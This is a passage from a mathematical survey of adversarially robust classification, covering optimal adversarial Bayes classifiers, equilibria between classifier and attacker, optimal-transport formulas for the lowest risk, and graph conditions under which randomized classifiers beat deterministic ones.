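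Closed balls are harder because protected points of different classes must be more than 2ε apart. Distances can all be greater than 2ε yet converge to 2ε, and the attacker can move two points exactly 2ε apart to their midpoint.

The choice between open and closed balls makes no difference if every class has a density. We can take the optimal sets for open balls and delete from each one the points at a distance of exactly 2ε from another set. The deleted points have zero volume, by the argument used earlier for points at distance ε from L, so they have no mass. Points remaining in different sets are more than 2ε apart, and the corresponding classifier has the same risk against closed balls as the original had against open ones. No classifier can do better against closed balls, since an attacker with closed balls is at least as strong as one with open balls. One class can lack a density, because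 it is enough to delete points from one set in each pair.

A measurable classifier also attains the lowest risk when the data are finite. This sketch leaves open only the case of closed balls with three or more classes, at least two of which have no density, for example because their data lie on curves or surfaces.

### When optimal classifiers differ

An adversarial Bayes classifier is rarely strictly unique, and differences on sets of zero probability can't be ignored because they can change the adversarial risk. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* therefore proposes a different way to decide which differences matter when there are two classes.

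Let A₁ and A₂ be the label 1 regions of two optimal classifiers. The paper calls the classifiers equivalent up to degeneracy if every Borel set that contains A₁ ∩ A₂ and lies inside A₁ ∪ A₂ is also optimal. Any Borel relabeling of the points where the two classifiers disagree then leaves the risk at its minimum. The optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy if any two optimal classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

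In one of the paper's examples, ε = 1/8, class 0 has density 1/5 for |x| ≤ 1/4, and class 1 has density 3/5 for 1/4 < |x| ≤ 1. Answering 1 everywhere is optimal and misclassifies all of class 0, for a risk of 0.1. The risk is still 0.1 if the classifier instead answers 0 on any subset of [−1/8, 1/8], however irregular. The adversary cannot move any class 1 input into this interval, so class 1 is still classified correctly. It can move every class 0 input except the one at 0 out of the interval, so almost all of class 0 is still misclassified. All of these classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy.

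In the two-point example with equal masses, however, answering 0 on the whole overlap and answering 1 on the whole overlap are both optimal, but splitting the overlap at its midpoint is not. The two optimal classifiers are therefore not equivalent. Under attack, the first misclassifies class 1 and the second misclassifies class 0.

The paper proves that when the data have a density and ε is positive, the optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when all optimal classifiers have the same class 0 error under attack, or equivalently the same class 1 error. Uniqueness also holds exactly when some optimal attack leaves almost no perturbed inputs at which both labels are equally likely. Part of this theory requires a density because, without one, equivalence up to degeneracy can fail to be an equivalence relation.

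In one dimension, the paper shows that every optimal classifier for such data is equivalent to a tidy one, made of intervals longer than 2ε with gaps longer than 2ε between them. Let a be the left end of an interval with label 1, and let p₀ and p₁ be the class densities. Moving a slightly to the right protects class 0 inputs near a − ε and exposes class 1 inputs near a + ε. At the optimum these effects must balance, so if the densities are continuous,

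p₀(a − ε) = p₁(a + ε).

A similar equation holds at each right end. To find the optimal classifiers, one can solve these equations, form all the tidy sets whose endpoints are solutions, and compare their risks. When ε = 0, the equation becomes p₀(a) = p₁(a), the usual condition for the boundary of a Bayes classifier.

According to the paper, follow-up work shows that if the data have a density, adversarial training with a convex loss is consistent if and only if the optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Training is consistent if the adversarial zero-one risk approaches its minimum whenever the average convex loss under attack approaches its own.

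Changing the loss does not remove every kind of non-uniqueness. García Trillos and García Trillos consider cross-entropy, the loss most neural networks are trained with, which is strictly convex. Strict convexity often makes an optimum unique. But if the attacker has a hard limit of ε, the risk does not depend on the classifier's answers at points farther than ε from all the data, so the designer can change those answers freely.

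### Continuous randomized solutions

The existence theorems for randomized classifiers give Borel functions, which may be discontinuous. In *On a Class of Adversarial Classification Problems which admit a Continuous Solution*, Carlier and Sylvestre (2025) study a zero-sum game in which the attacker incurs a transport cost. They show that, under quite general assumptions on the losses and costs, the game has an equilibrium in which the classifier is continuous, or even Lipschitz, meaning that its probabilities change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. They also study a version with a regularization similar to softmax, the usual function for turning a network's scores into probabilities, and report numerical results.

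For the zero-one loss, a formula that García Trillos and García Trillos give for the optimal classifier explains how a smooth cost can produce a smooth classifier. Let c(x, x′) be the cost of moving an input from x to x′, and let g_i(x) be the value that the dual problem assigns to a class i data point at x. The probability of label i at x′ is the largest value of

g_i(x) − c(x, x′)

over the class i data points x, or 0 if all these values are negative. If c changes by at most L when x′ moves by one unit, then so does the maximum, and the classifier is Lipschitz.

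If the attacker has a hard limit of ε, the attacker's cost function is discontinuous, and a continuous optimal classifier may not exist. Suppose class 0 is uniform on [−1, 0] and class 1 is uniform on [2ε, 2ε + 1]. The classifier that assigns 0 up to and including ε and 1 beyond has zero adversarial risk, since the attacker can cause an error only at the single input 2ε. Any classifier with zero risk must assign 0 with probability 1 just to the left of ε and 1 with probability 1 just to the right, so it cannot be continuous. Carlier and Sylvestre's assumptions therefore cannot allow the hard limit together with the zero-one loss.

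If a continuous solution exists on R^d, it is either randomized or constant, because a continuous classifier can change from one label to another only by passing through inputs where it assigns both labels positive probability.

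## How optimal deterministic classifiers fit with missing pure equilibria

With two classes and no penalty on the attacker, a deterministic classifier can attain the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier, including randomized ones. Pinot and colleagues prove that their two-class game has no pure equilibrium, and they infer that no deterministic classifier is the most robust. These results seem to contradict each other, but the theorems are compatible because a pure equilibrium needs an optimal attack as well as an optimal classifier.

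Let U be the lowest worst-case error of any deterministic classifier, and let L be the highest error that an attacker can guarantee by committing to an attack first. As shown earlier, the classifier in a pure equilibrium attains U. By the same reasoning, the attack attains L, and L = U. Conversely, if L = U, any classifier that attains U and any attack that attains L form an equilibrium.

Minimizing adversarial risk involves only U. A rule that hampers an attacker who commits first can lower L and remove every equilibrium without affecting the optimal classifier's performance. The game of Pinot and colleagues has two rules that can create a gap between L and U. It penalizes the attacker for moving points, and it requires an attack to send each labelled input to a single point.

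### When the attacker pays for each move

Suppose class 0 is at 0 and class 1 is at 1, with mass 1/2 each, and let ε = 0.6. The balls around the two points overlap on [0.4, 0.6]. The attacker can move either point into the overlap, but can't move either one to the other's starting position. The attacker's payoff is the error minus a penalty of λ per unit of mass moved. A classifier's penalized score is the highest payoff the attacker can get against it. U and L now refer to this payoff.

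With λ = 0 there is a pure equilibrium. The attacker moves both points to 0.5, the classifier labels the whole overlap 0, and the error is 1/2. The attacker gains nothing by moving the class 0 point, since the classifier labels it correctly wherever it goes. Pinot and colleagues object to equilibria with such moves, but the move helps an attacker who has to commit first, because with class 0 mass at 0.5, the defender cannot remove the error by switching the label there to 1.

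For any λ between 0 and 1, that move only lowers the attacker's payoff, so the attacker's best reply leaves the class 0 point in its original position. Only class 1 mass then enters the overlap, so the defender switches the answer there to 1. The attacker responds by returning the class 1 point to its original position and moving the class 0 point into the overlap. The defender then switches the answer back to 0, and the cycle repeats.

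Both classifiers in this cycle are optimal among deterministic ones. Any deterministic classifier gives only one label at 0.5, so the attacker can always cause an error on one of the two points by moving it there, for a payoff of at least (1 − λ)/2. Either classifier in the cycle limits the attacker to exactly that payoff. An attacker who commits first does worse, because the defender can label both points correctly unless they meet. If they meet, the error is 1/2 and the penalty is λ, for a payoff of 1/2 − λ. The attacker can also leave both points in place for a payoff of 0, so L = max(0, 1/2 − λ). For λ = 1/4, U = (1 − λ)/2 = 3/8 and L = 1/4.

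A randomized classifier can bring the penalized score down to L. If it answers 1 on the overlap with probability p, and correctly elsewhere in the two balls, its score is

½ max(0, p − λ) + ½ max(0, 1 − p − λ),

and a fair coin makes this equal to max(0, 1/2 − λ).

| λ | Best deterministic score | Best randomized score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
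| 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3/4 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |

Thresholding cannot turn the coin into an equally good deterministic classifier, for the same reason as with the mixtures of Pinot and colleagues. The penalty is inside the supremum, so the attacker can decide separately for each threshold classifier whether a move is worth the penalty. With λ = 1/4, the class 0 point contributes 1/4 per unit of mass under the coin. Under the coin's threshold classifiers, it contributes 3/4 for half of the thresholds and 0 for the other half, which averages 3/8.

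### What the penalized score rewards

At λ = 1/4, the coin scores better than either deterministic classifier because the attacker incurs a larger penalty against it, not because it makes fewer mistakes. Against either deterministic classifier, the attacker moves one point, causes an error of 1/2 and incurs a penalty of 1/8. Against the coin, it moves both points, causes the same error and incurs a penalty of 1/4. Counting the larger penalty in the classifier's favor makes sense if the defender benefits from it, but this is a different goal from minimizing adversarial risk, which is 1/2 for all three classifiers.

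A penalty can also deter attacks altogether, and then randomness does prevent mistakes. If λ is above 1/2, the penalty for a move that works half the time exceeds its expected gain, so the attacker leaves both points alone and the fair-coin classifier makes no errors. Against either deterministic classifier, the attacker still moves one point and causes an error of 1/2. Even at λ = 1/4, a defender who cares only about mistakes can reduce them with a biased coin. If the classifier answers 1 on the overlap with probability just under 1/4, the attacker no longer gains by moving the class 0 point and moves only the class 1 point, so the total error is just over 3/8.

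All of this depends on the penalty the attacker actually faces. An attacker who ignores it can still move both points and cause an error of 1/2 against any of these coins. The theorem on penalized attackers therefore supports randomness where the penalty for attacking is high, but it does not show that randomness lowers the worst-case error.

The norm penalty, which is λ times the distance moved, gives a similar result. If the classifier predicts 0 on the whole overlap, the class 1 point has to move only 0.4 to cause an error, so the best deterministic score is (1 − 0.4λ)/2. The two points must move a total distance of 1 to meet, so an attacker who commits first gets (1 − λ)/2. A randomized classifier attains this lower value if it predicts 1 at each point x of the overlap with probability λx, because the class 0 point's chance of causing an error then rises exactly as fast as its penalty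 as it moves further. For λ = 1/4, the best deterministic score is 0.45 and the randomized score is 0.375.

Any positive penalty can destroy an exact equilibrium, but a small penalty leaves an approximate one. If a classifier and an attack are in equilibrium without a penalty, adding the mass penalty lowers the payoff of any attack by at most λ, so the attacker can gain at most λ by switching. The defender still gains nothing by switching, because the penalty does not depend on the classifier. In the two-point example, the attacker's gain from switching is λ/2.

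An exact equilibrium does exist when the classifier may randomize. The saddle-point theorem of García Trillos and colleagues covers both kinds of penalty in Euclidean space if the attack may split the mass at a point.

### When an attack cannot split a point

Removing the penalty from the game does not always restore a pure equilibrium. In the earlier three-point example, class 0 is at 0 with mass 1/2, class 1 is at −1 and 1 with mass 1/4 each, and ε = 0.6. U is 1/2. L is also 1/2 if the attacker can split the class 0 mass evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, but it is only 1/4 if the attack must be a function, which sends all of that mass to one point.

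The defender's best reply to such a function can be a poor classifier. Suppose the attacker sends the class 0 mass and the right-hand point to 0.5, and the left-hand point to −0.5. The defender can reduce the error to 1/4 by predicting 1 on the left-hand ball and 0 on the rest of the middle ball. But if the attacker then sends the class 0 mass to −0.5 instead, the classifier mislabels all of it as well as the right-hand point. The error rises to 3/4, above the 1/2 that the optimal classifier guarantees.

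Pydi and Jog prove that, against a fixed Borel classifier, attacks that are functions can cause exactly as much expected loss as attacks that split mass. Allowing attacks to split mass therefore cannot change the adversarial risk, though it can determine whether an equilibrium exists.

It also means that U − L does not always measure how much randomness can help the classifier. When attacks may split mass, the difference equals the randomization gap, as in the triangle. Here, where attacks are functions, the difference is 1/4 but the randomization gap is zero, so the attacker would benefit from randomness and the classifier would not. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, describe an attack that can split mass as a randomized strategy. In the example, tossing a coin to decide whether all the class 0 mass goes left or right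 gives the same average distribution as sending half each way.

Splitting is unnecessary in the original version of the example, in which Meunier and colleagues use a radius of ε = 1. All three points can then meet at 0, where the two classes have equal mass, so a function guarantees an error of 1/2. Splitting is also unnecessary at ε = 0.6 if the class 0 data are spread evenly over [−0.05, 0.05] instead of concentrated at 0, because a function can send the left half to −0.5 and the right half to 0.5.

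More generally, if no single point in R^d has positive mass, a function can imitate any splitting attack. The attacker divides the space into small regions, cuts each region's mass into slices and sends the slices to the different destinations. A slice may start slightly further from its destination than the original mass did, so the imitation can require a radius slightly above ε, but this excess can be made arbitrarily small.

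### Matching the two classes

When the attacker faces no penalty and may split mass, L and U are equal for two classes, and optimal transport gives their common value. If two inputs are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to their midpoint. The lowest adversarial risk is the largest amount of class 0 mass that we can pair with an equal amount of class 1 mass, using only pairs at most 2ε apart.

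No classifier, even a randomized one, can do better. At the point where the two members of a pair meet, the classifier's error probabilities on them sum to 1, so each unit of class 0 mass in the pairing forces one unit of error.

To show that a deterministic classifier can reach this bound, choose a set B of class 1 points to protect, and answer 1 exactly on the points within ε of B. The classifier gives up the class 1 points outside B and the class 0 points within 2ε of B. Its error is therefore at most

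P₁(Bᶜ) + P₀(B²ᵋ),

where P₀ and P₁ are the class distributions with their shares of the mass, and B²ᵋ is the set of points within 2ε of B. The smallest value of this expression equals M. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that for finite data this is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem. In a graph whose edges only join points of one kind to points of another, the largest number of edges without a shared endpoint equals the smallest number of points that touch every edge. The edges are the attacker's pairs, and the points that touch them are the ones that the classifier gives up.

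For instance, let ε = 0.5 and take six points on a line with mass 1/6 each. Class 0 is at 0, 2 and 6, and class 1 is at 1, 5.5 and 10. The class 1 point at 1 can pair with the point at 0 or the one at 2, but has only enough mass for one of them. The point at 5.5 can pair with the one at 6, and the point at 10 is too far from the others to pair. So M = 1/3. A classifier that predicts class 1 only beyond 9 also has adversarial risk 1/3, because it misclassifies the points at 1 and 5.5 and classifies the other four correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε.

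If the classes have equal shares, the formula is

lowest adversarial risk = ½ (1 − D_ε(p₀, p₁)).

Here p₀ and p₁ are the class distributions, each scaled to total mass 1. D_ε is the smallest possible fraction of mass in pairs more than 2ε apart when all the mass of p₀ is paired with the mass of p₁. In the six-point example, D_ε is 1/3, which again gives a risk of 1/3. For ε = 0, D_ε is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and the formula gives the ordinary Bayes risk.

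Bhagoji and colleagues prove a version that also covers attacks not limited to balls, by asking whether the attacker can move two inputs to the same point. They assume that the set of points each input can be moved to is nonempty and closed, and varies with the input in a suitably continuous way. They also state that some measurable classifier attains the optimum. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a shorter proof using Kantorovich duality, the general duality theorem of optimal transport. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also derives exact formulas for the lowest error under attack.

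In their 2022 paper, Pydi and Jog extend the formula to unequal shares w₀ ≥ w₁:

lowest adversarial risk = w₁ (1 − inf D_ε(q, p₁)).

The infimum is over probability distributions q for which w₁q ≤ w₀p₀ everywhere. Such a q describes a part of the larger class that has the same mass as the smaller class, so the formula again gives M. The proof starts with finite data, where the dual of the pairing problem is again a linear program with an optimal solution of zeros and ones.

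They state this formula for every complete separable metric space, but it also needs the midpoint property, which means that any two points have another point halfway between them. For example, a space might have only two points, one for each class, at distance 1. If ε = 0.6, the points are less than 2ε apart, so the formula treats them as a pair and gives a risk of 1/2 when the classes are equally likely. But neither point can move, so a classifier can label both correctly. The version by Bhagoji and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't use distances.

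The formula also explains the bell-curve equilibrium that Pinot and colleagues call trivial. Bhagoji and colleagues study two Gaussian classes with equal shares, the same covariance and opposite means. They prove that shifting each whole class by a fixed amount towards the other is an optimal attack, and that a linear classifier is optimal. In one dimension, with means −1 and 1, standard deviation 1 and ε = 0.5, the shift moves the means to −0.5 and 0.5 and raises the lowest possible risk from about 0.16 to about 0.31. The attack moves many points that it cannot turn into errors, but no classifier can achieve a risk below about 0.31 against it.

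### Exact and approximate equilibria without a penalty

The best pairing gives an attack. When the two members of a pair are at most 2ε apart, the attacker moves both to their midpoint. All other mass stays where it is. Every classifier then errs on at least M. If the pairing matches one data point with several others, as in the three-point example, the attack must split that point's mass.

Pydi and Jog describe the permitted attacks with the ∞-Wasserstein distance. Two distributions are within ε of each other if some transport plan, which may split mass, turns one into the other without moving any mass further than ε. In the 2019 paper they show that this model gives the same adversarial risk as an attacker who chooses a random destination for each input.

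Their strongest result is that an exact pure equilibrium exists in R^d for any class shares. The proof uses the inequality for unions and intersections that also explained why voting works. This inequality holds for each class's error separately. Set functions with this property and some continuity are called 2-alternating capacities. Peter Huber and Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that such capacities guarantee a least favourable pair of distributions, the two permitted distributions that are hardest to tell apart. An optimal test for this pair is also optimal in the worst case. In the adversarial game, the pair is the attack and the test is the classifier.

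As stated, the theorem lets the defender use any Lebesgue measurable set, which is too broad a class. An attack in the plane can concentrate probability on a line, and some Lebesgue measurable sets have no well-defined probability under the resulting distribution. An equilibrium still exists. The saddle-point theorem of García Trillos and colleagues gives an attack and an optimal Borel randomized classifier. With two classes, almost every threshold classifier derived from this classifier has the same adversarial risk, and any of these forms a pure equilibrium with that attack. The argument also applies to other spaces in which every bounded sequence has a convergent subsequence.

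For more general spaces with the midpoint property, Pydi and Jog prove less:

- With equal shares, L = U and some attack attains L, but they do not show that a classifier attains U.
- With unequal shares, they prove only that L = U. Yet their earlier theorem on transport shows that a best pairing exists in this case too, so sending the pairs to their midpoints again gives an optimal attack.

In both cases, for every δ > 0, a classifier whose risk is close to U and an attack that guarantees an error close to L form an approximate pure equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than δ by switching. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues mention only this approximate result when they contrast Pydi and Jog with Pinot and colleagues, although the equilibrium in R^d is exact.

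An equilibrium attack works without knowledge of the classifier. When there is no penalty, it does as well against the optimal classifier as an attack tailored to that classifier, contrary to Pinot and colleagues' conclusion that such transferable attacks always do strictly worse. Tailoring the attack still helps against worse classifiers, such as the rule with its boundary at 0.5 in the two-point example.

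The equilibrium classifier is likewise not the best reply to every attack. If the attacker moves only the class 1 point into the overlap, answering 1 there is better than answering 0. A classifier that was the best reply to every attack would have to answer both 0 and 1 on the overlap. Neither a deterministic nor a randomized classifier can do this, so this standard is too strict to favour either kind.

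Pinot and colleagues keep the limit ε and add a penalty. Pydi and Jog attribute the contrast with their own results to this penalty, but mistakenly describe it as a replacement for the limit. Pinot and colleagues also require attacks to be functions, which can by itself prevent an equilibrium when single points have positive mass. The table lists the conditions for each theorem.

| Theorem | Classes | Penalty for moves | Attacker's strategies | Conclusion |
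|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues, equilibrium | 2 | Yes, 0 < λ < 1 | Functions | No pure equilibrium |
| Pinot and colleagues, mixtures | 2 | Yes, 0 < λ < 1 | Functions | For each deterministic classifier, some mixture has a lower penalized score |
| Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, thresholds | 2 | No | Functions or splitting, with the same result | For each randomized classifier, some deterministic one has no higher adversarial risk |
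| Bhagoji and colleagues | 2, equal shares | No | Functions or splitting, with the same result | The transport formula gives the lowest risk, and a deterministic classifier attains it |
| Pydi and Jog, R^d | 2 | No | Splitting allowed | Exact pure equilibrium |
| Pydi and Jog, spaces with midpoints | 2 | No | Splitting allowed | L = U and approximate pure equilibria; an optimal attack for equal shares |
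| Meunier and colleagues | Any number | No | Splitting allowed | Approximate equilibria with mixtures from a given family of classifiers |
| García Trillos and colleagues | Any number | Optional | Splitting allowed | Exact equilibrium with a randomized classifier |

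## Which data distributions reward randomization, and by how much

With three or more classes, randomized classifiers have an advantage on only some data distributions. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2025) ask which ones, and for finitely many data points they give a partial answer based on which ε-balls overlap.

### Conflicts as a graph

The conflict graph has a dot for each data point and a line between two dots if the points have different labels and lie at most 2ε apart. The conflict hypergraph of Dai and colleagues also includes larger sets of differently labelled points whose ε-balls share a point. In the triangle example, the conflict graph is the same for every ε from 0.5 upwards, but the hypergraph gains the set of all three points at ε = 0.577. Both depend on the positions, the labels and ε, but not on the masses.

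A packing is a set of data points with no two in conflict. The best success under attack that a deterministic classifier can achieve is the mass of the heaviest packing, which is the optimum of the earlier integer program. The best a randomized classifier can achieve is the optimum of the linear program, or fractional optimum, which is the largest weighted sum of the robust success probabilities q_v subject to the conflict constraints. The randomization gap is the fractional optimum minus the mass of the heaviest packing.

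The answer uses four terms from graph theory:

- A clique is a set of dots with a line between every two of them, such as a triangle, or a square with both diagonals.
- A hole is a ring of four or more dots in which each dot has lines to its two neighbours and to no other dot in the ring. The smallest odd hole is a pentagon without diagonals.
- An anti-hole is the reverse, a ring in which each dot has lines to every other dot except its two neighbours. With five dots this is a five-pointed star, which is the pentagon again in a different order. The next odd anti-hole has seven dots, each with lines to four others.
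- A perfect graph is one that contains no odd hole and no odd anti-hole.

### A ring of five points

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues illustrate the smallest odd hole with five equally likely points of different classes. Suppose these are the corners of a regular pentagon with sides of length 1 and diagonals of 1.618. If 0.5 ≤ ε < 0.809, only neighbouring corners conflict. Any three corners include two neighbours, so a deterministic classifier can protect at most two corners, and its lowest risk is 3/5.

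Any three corners also include two that are not neighbours, so no three balls meet. A randomized classifier can therefore toss a fair coin in each overlap and reach a risk of 1/2. It can't do better. Each corner belongs to two sides, so adding the constraints for the five sides gives

2(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅) ≤ 5,

and the average success is at most 1/2. The matching attack sends half of each corner's mass to the midpoint of each adjoining side. The gap is 3/5 − 1/2 = 1/10.

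The example needs only three classes, because corners that do not conflict can share a label. The labels could be 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 in order around the pentagon.

### Two sources of the gap

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues split the gap between the best randomized success, a, and the best deterministic success, c, in two by placing a third quantity, b, between them. Here b is the best value of the linear program when the q_v must sum to at most 1 over every clique, even if its balls have no common point.

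Every conflict is a clique, so the clique constraints are at least as strict as the real ones, and b ≤ a. A packing contains at most one point from each clique, so it satisfies the stricter constraints too, and c ≤ b. The gap is therefore a sum of two parts, neither of them negative:

gap = (a − b) + (b − c).

The first part can be positive only if some clique has balls with no common point. If there is no such clique, the hypergraph is called conformal, and a = b. The second part can be positive only if the conflict graph is not perfect. By a theorem in graph theory, a graph is perfect exactly when every corner of the region defined by its clique constraints has only zeros and ones as coordinates. A linear program of this kind has an optimal solution at a corner, so b = c when the graph is perfect.

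The pentagon with five classes shows both sources, at different radii.

| Perturbation radius | Deterministic risk | Randomized risk | a − b | b − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ≤ ε < 0.809 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/10 |
| 0.809 ≤ ε < 0.851 | 4/5 | 2/3 | 2/15 | 0 |
| ε ≥ 0.851 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 0 |

When ε reaches 0.809, half the length of a diagonal, every pair of corners conflicts, so a deterministic classifier can protect only one corner. The balls around any three consecutive corners share a point, but those around other sets of three do not until ε reaches 0.851, the distance from a corner to the centre. Between these two values of ε, every q_v can be 1/3. The gap is larger than before, and it now comes entirely from cliques whose balls have no common point.

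### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem fixes the points, their labels and ε, and leaves the masses free. Some choice of positive masses gives a positive gap if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The conflict graph has a clique whose balls have no common point.
- The conflict graph has an odd hole or an odd anti-hole.

Splitting the gap shows that one of the two is necessary. To prove the other direction, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues again use general results on linear programs, but it can also be calculated directly by putting equal masses on the points of the structure and none elsewhere.

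Suppose first that the structure is a clique of m points, and that at most s of their balls share a common point, with s < m. A deterministic classifier can protect only one of the m points, so its success is at most 1/m. A randomized classifier can set every q_v to 1/s, so the gap is at least 1/s − 1/m.

In an odd hole with n points, a deterministic classifier protects at most (n − 1)/2 points, a fraction of (n − 1)/(2n). A randomized classifier achieves 1/2, so the gap is 1/(2n). In an odd anti-hole, only ring neighbours are free of conflict, so a deterministic classifier protects at most two points, a fraction of 2/n. The largest clique has (n − 1)/2 points, so a randomized classifier can give every point v a success probability q_v of 2/(n − 1), and the gap is at least 2/(n(n − 1)).

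The theorem requires every point to have positive mass, but this calculation and the published proof both leave some points with none. The gap stays positive if each of those points receives a small enough mass, because both optima vary continuously with the masses.

A distribution can have a gap only if it contains one of the structures, but containing one does not guarantee a gap. In the pentagon with 0.5 ≤ ε < 0.809, the only extreme point of the permitted region with fractional coordinates has every q_v equal to 1/2, so the best randomized success is the larger of 1/2 and the deterministic optimum. If the masses are 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15 in order round the ring, a deterministic classifier can protect the first and third corners, which hold 0.6 of the mass. This exceeds 1/2, so the gap is zero even though the odd hole remains.

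### Data that never have a gap

With two classes, neither structure can occur. Every line in the conflict graph joins a point in class 0 to a point in class 1, so the graph is bipartite. Paths therefore alternate between the classes, which rules out a ring with an odd number of points. Odd anti-holes with seven or more points are also impossible because they contain triangles. A clique has at most two points, and the balls of two conflicting points overlap by definition. For finite data, this is another proof of the result that Gnecco Heredia and colleagues obtained in 2023 by thresholding.

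Data on a line have no gap for any number of classes. The argument is original, not a published theorem. Given any q_v that satisfy the conflict constraints, we sweep the line from left to right. When the ball around a data point v begins, we reserve a part of the interval [0, 1] with length q_v for v, and we release it when the ball ends. Points of the same class whose balls overlap get nested parts, and points of different classes get separate parts. There is always room because the largest q_v in each class at the current position add up to at most 1.

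Each number u between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that outputs, at each position, the class for which u is reserved there, or a fixed label if there is no such class. This classifier protects v whenever u lies in the part reserved for v, which happens with probability q_v if u is uniformly random. The average success of these classifiers is therefore at least the success given by the probabilities q_v, so at least one of them does at least that well. This conclusion fails for the triangle and the pentagon because the plane has no single direction in which to sweep.

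Under the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each coordinate separately, only the second source remains. The balls are cubes, and the earlier argument about three cubes works for any number of them. If every two cubes overlap, they all share a point, so every clique is a conflict.

Odd holes still occur under this norm, even in the plane. With ε = 1, the points (0, 0), (2, 0), (3, 2), (1, 3) and (−1, 2) form one, and equal masses again give a gap of 1/10. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also construct an anti-hole from seven points in seven dimensions. With equal masses, the best deterministic classifier has a success rate of 2/7 and the best randomized classifier 1/3, a gap of 1/21.

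### Gaps close to 1/2

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues get a large gap from cliques without a common point by extending their triangle, with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), to K equally likely points of different classes at the basis vectors of K-dimensional space. Once ε reaches 1/√2, all pairs conflict and the best deterministic risk is 1 − 1/K.

The balls around m of these points have a common point exactly when ε ≥ √((m − 1)/m). The reason is that the average of the m points lies at this distance from each of them, and no other point has a smaller sum of squared distances to them. Let s be the size of the largest conflict at a given ε. By symmetry, every set of s points is then a conflict, so the average of the q_v is at most 1/s. The randomized risk is 1 − 1/s, and the gap is exactly 1/s − 1/K. For ten classes:

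| Perturbation radius | Largest conflict | Randomized risk | Randomization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.707 ≤ ε < 0.816 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.816 ≤ ε < 0.866 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.233 |
| 0.866 ≤ ε < 0.894 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| ε ≥ 0.949 | 10 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the first row, the gap is 1/2 − 1/K, which approaches 1/2 as the number of classes K grows. But the example requires an attack radius within a fairly narrow range, has only one point per class, and fails under the ℓ∞ norm.

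Gnecco Heredia and colleagues therefore give a second construction, based on triangle-free conflict graphs, which works for every ℓp norm with p > 1 and allows several points per class. In such a graph no three balls of different classes meet, so every q_v can be 1/2 and the randomized risk is at most 1/2. With equal masses, the best deterministic classifier's success rate is the share of points in the largest packing. The construction therefore needs triangle-free graphs in which every packing is small.

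Cleve, Dagum and Chung (1993), in *A note on constructive lower bounds for the Ramsey numbers R(3, t)*, provide a step that enlarges any triangle-free graph G. Arrange six copies of G in a circle, and add two kinds of lines:

- Whenever G has a line between u and v, join u in each copy to v in the next copy, and v to u in the same way.
- Join each dot to its own duplicate in the opposite copy.

The new graph still has no triangles. It has six times as many dots as G, but its largest packing is at most four times as large. To see why, let α be the size of the largest packing in G, and let S₁, …, S₆ be the parts of a packing in the six copies, all viewed as subsets of G. The first kind of line makes the union of any two consecutive parts a packing in G, so S₁ ∪ S₂, S₃ ∪ S₄ and S₅ ∪ S₆ have at most α dots each, or 3α in total. This total counts a dot only once when it is in both parts of a pair,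 so those repeated dots must be counted again. No dot is repeated in two different pairs, because any two pairs include opposite copies, and the second kind of line prevents the same dot from being chosen in both. The first kind of line ensures that the repeated dots from all three pairs together form a packing in G, so there are at most α of them. The whole packing therefore has at most 4α dots.

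Each round thus multiplies the deterministic success by at most 2/3. Starting from the ring of five:

| Rounds | Data points | Largest packing, at most | Gap, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 30 | 8 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 180 | 32 | 0.322 |
| 5 | 38,880 | 2,048 | 0.447 |
| 10 | 302,330,880 | 2,097,152 | 0.493 |

The graph can be turned into data under the ℓ∞ norm by making each dot a point with one coordinate per dot, measured in units of 2ε. A point's coordinate is 0 for its own dot, 0.9 for each dot it shares a line with, and 1.1 for every other dot. Two points are then 0.9 apart if a line joins them and 1.1 apart otherwise.

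For other norms, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use one coordinate per line and one per dot, which makes the distances much more alike. Under the Euclidean norm, before rescaling, the squared distance between two of the n points is 2n − 2 if they are joined by a line and 2n if they are not. (The paper mistakenly gives 2n − 1 instead of 2n − 2, but this does not affect the result.) With 30 points, the two distances differ by less than 2%, so this exact pattern of conflicts exists only for a narrow range of ε.

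The labels come from colouring the graph so that any two dots joined by a line get different colours. A triangle-free graph with n dots needs at most on the order of √(n/log n) colours, so there can be far fewer classes than points.

Far smaller triangle-free examples exist. The Ramsey number R(3, k) is the smallest N for which every graph with N dots contains a triangle or a packing of k dots. *A short proof that R(3,k) = Θ(k²/log k)* (2026) presents a construction that gives the best known lower bound and includes Shearer's proof of the upper bound. Ignoring lower-order terms, these bounds imply that a triangle-free graph with on the order of 100,000 dots can give a gap of 0.49, compared with more than 300 million dots in the explicit construction. All these examples get their gap from odd holes. Nobody has yet built large gaps from anti-holes, which Gnecco Heredia and colleagues leave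 as an open question.

### The largest possible gap

No distribution has a gap of 1/2 or more, whether the data are finite or continuous. The following proof is original. Given a randomized classifier h, let f predict the label to which h assigns probability above 1/2, or label 1 if there is no such label.

Take a data point with label y, and let q be the lowest probability that h gives to y anywhere in the ball. If q > 1/2, then f answers y throughout the ball and makes no error. If q ≤ 1/2, the error of f is at most 1, while the error of h under attack is 1 − q, which is at least 1/2. In both cases the error of f is at most twice that of h, so averaging over the data gives

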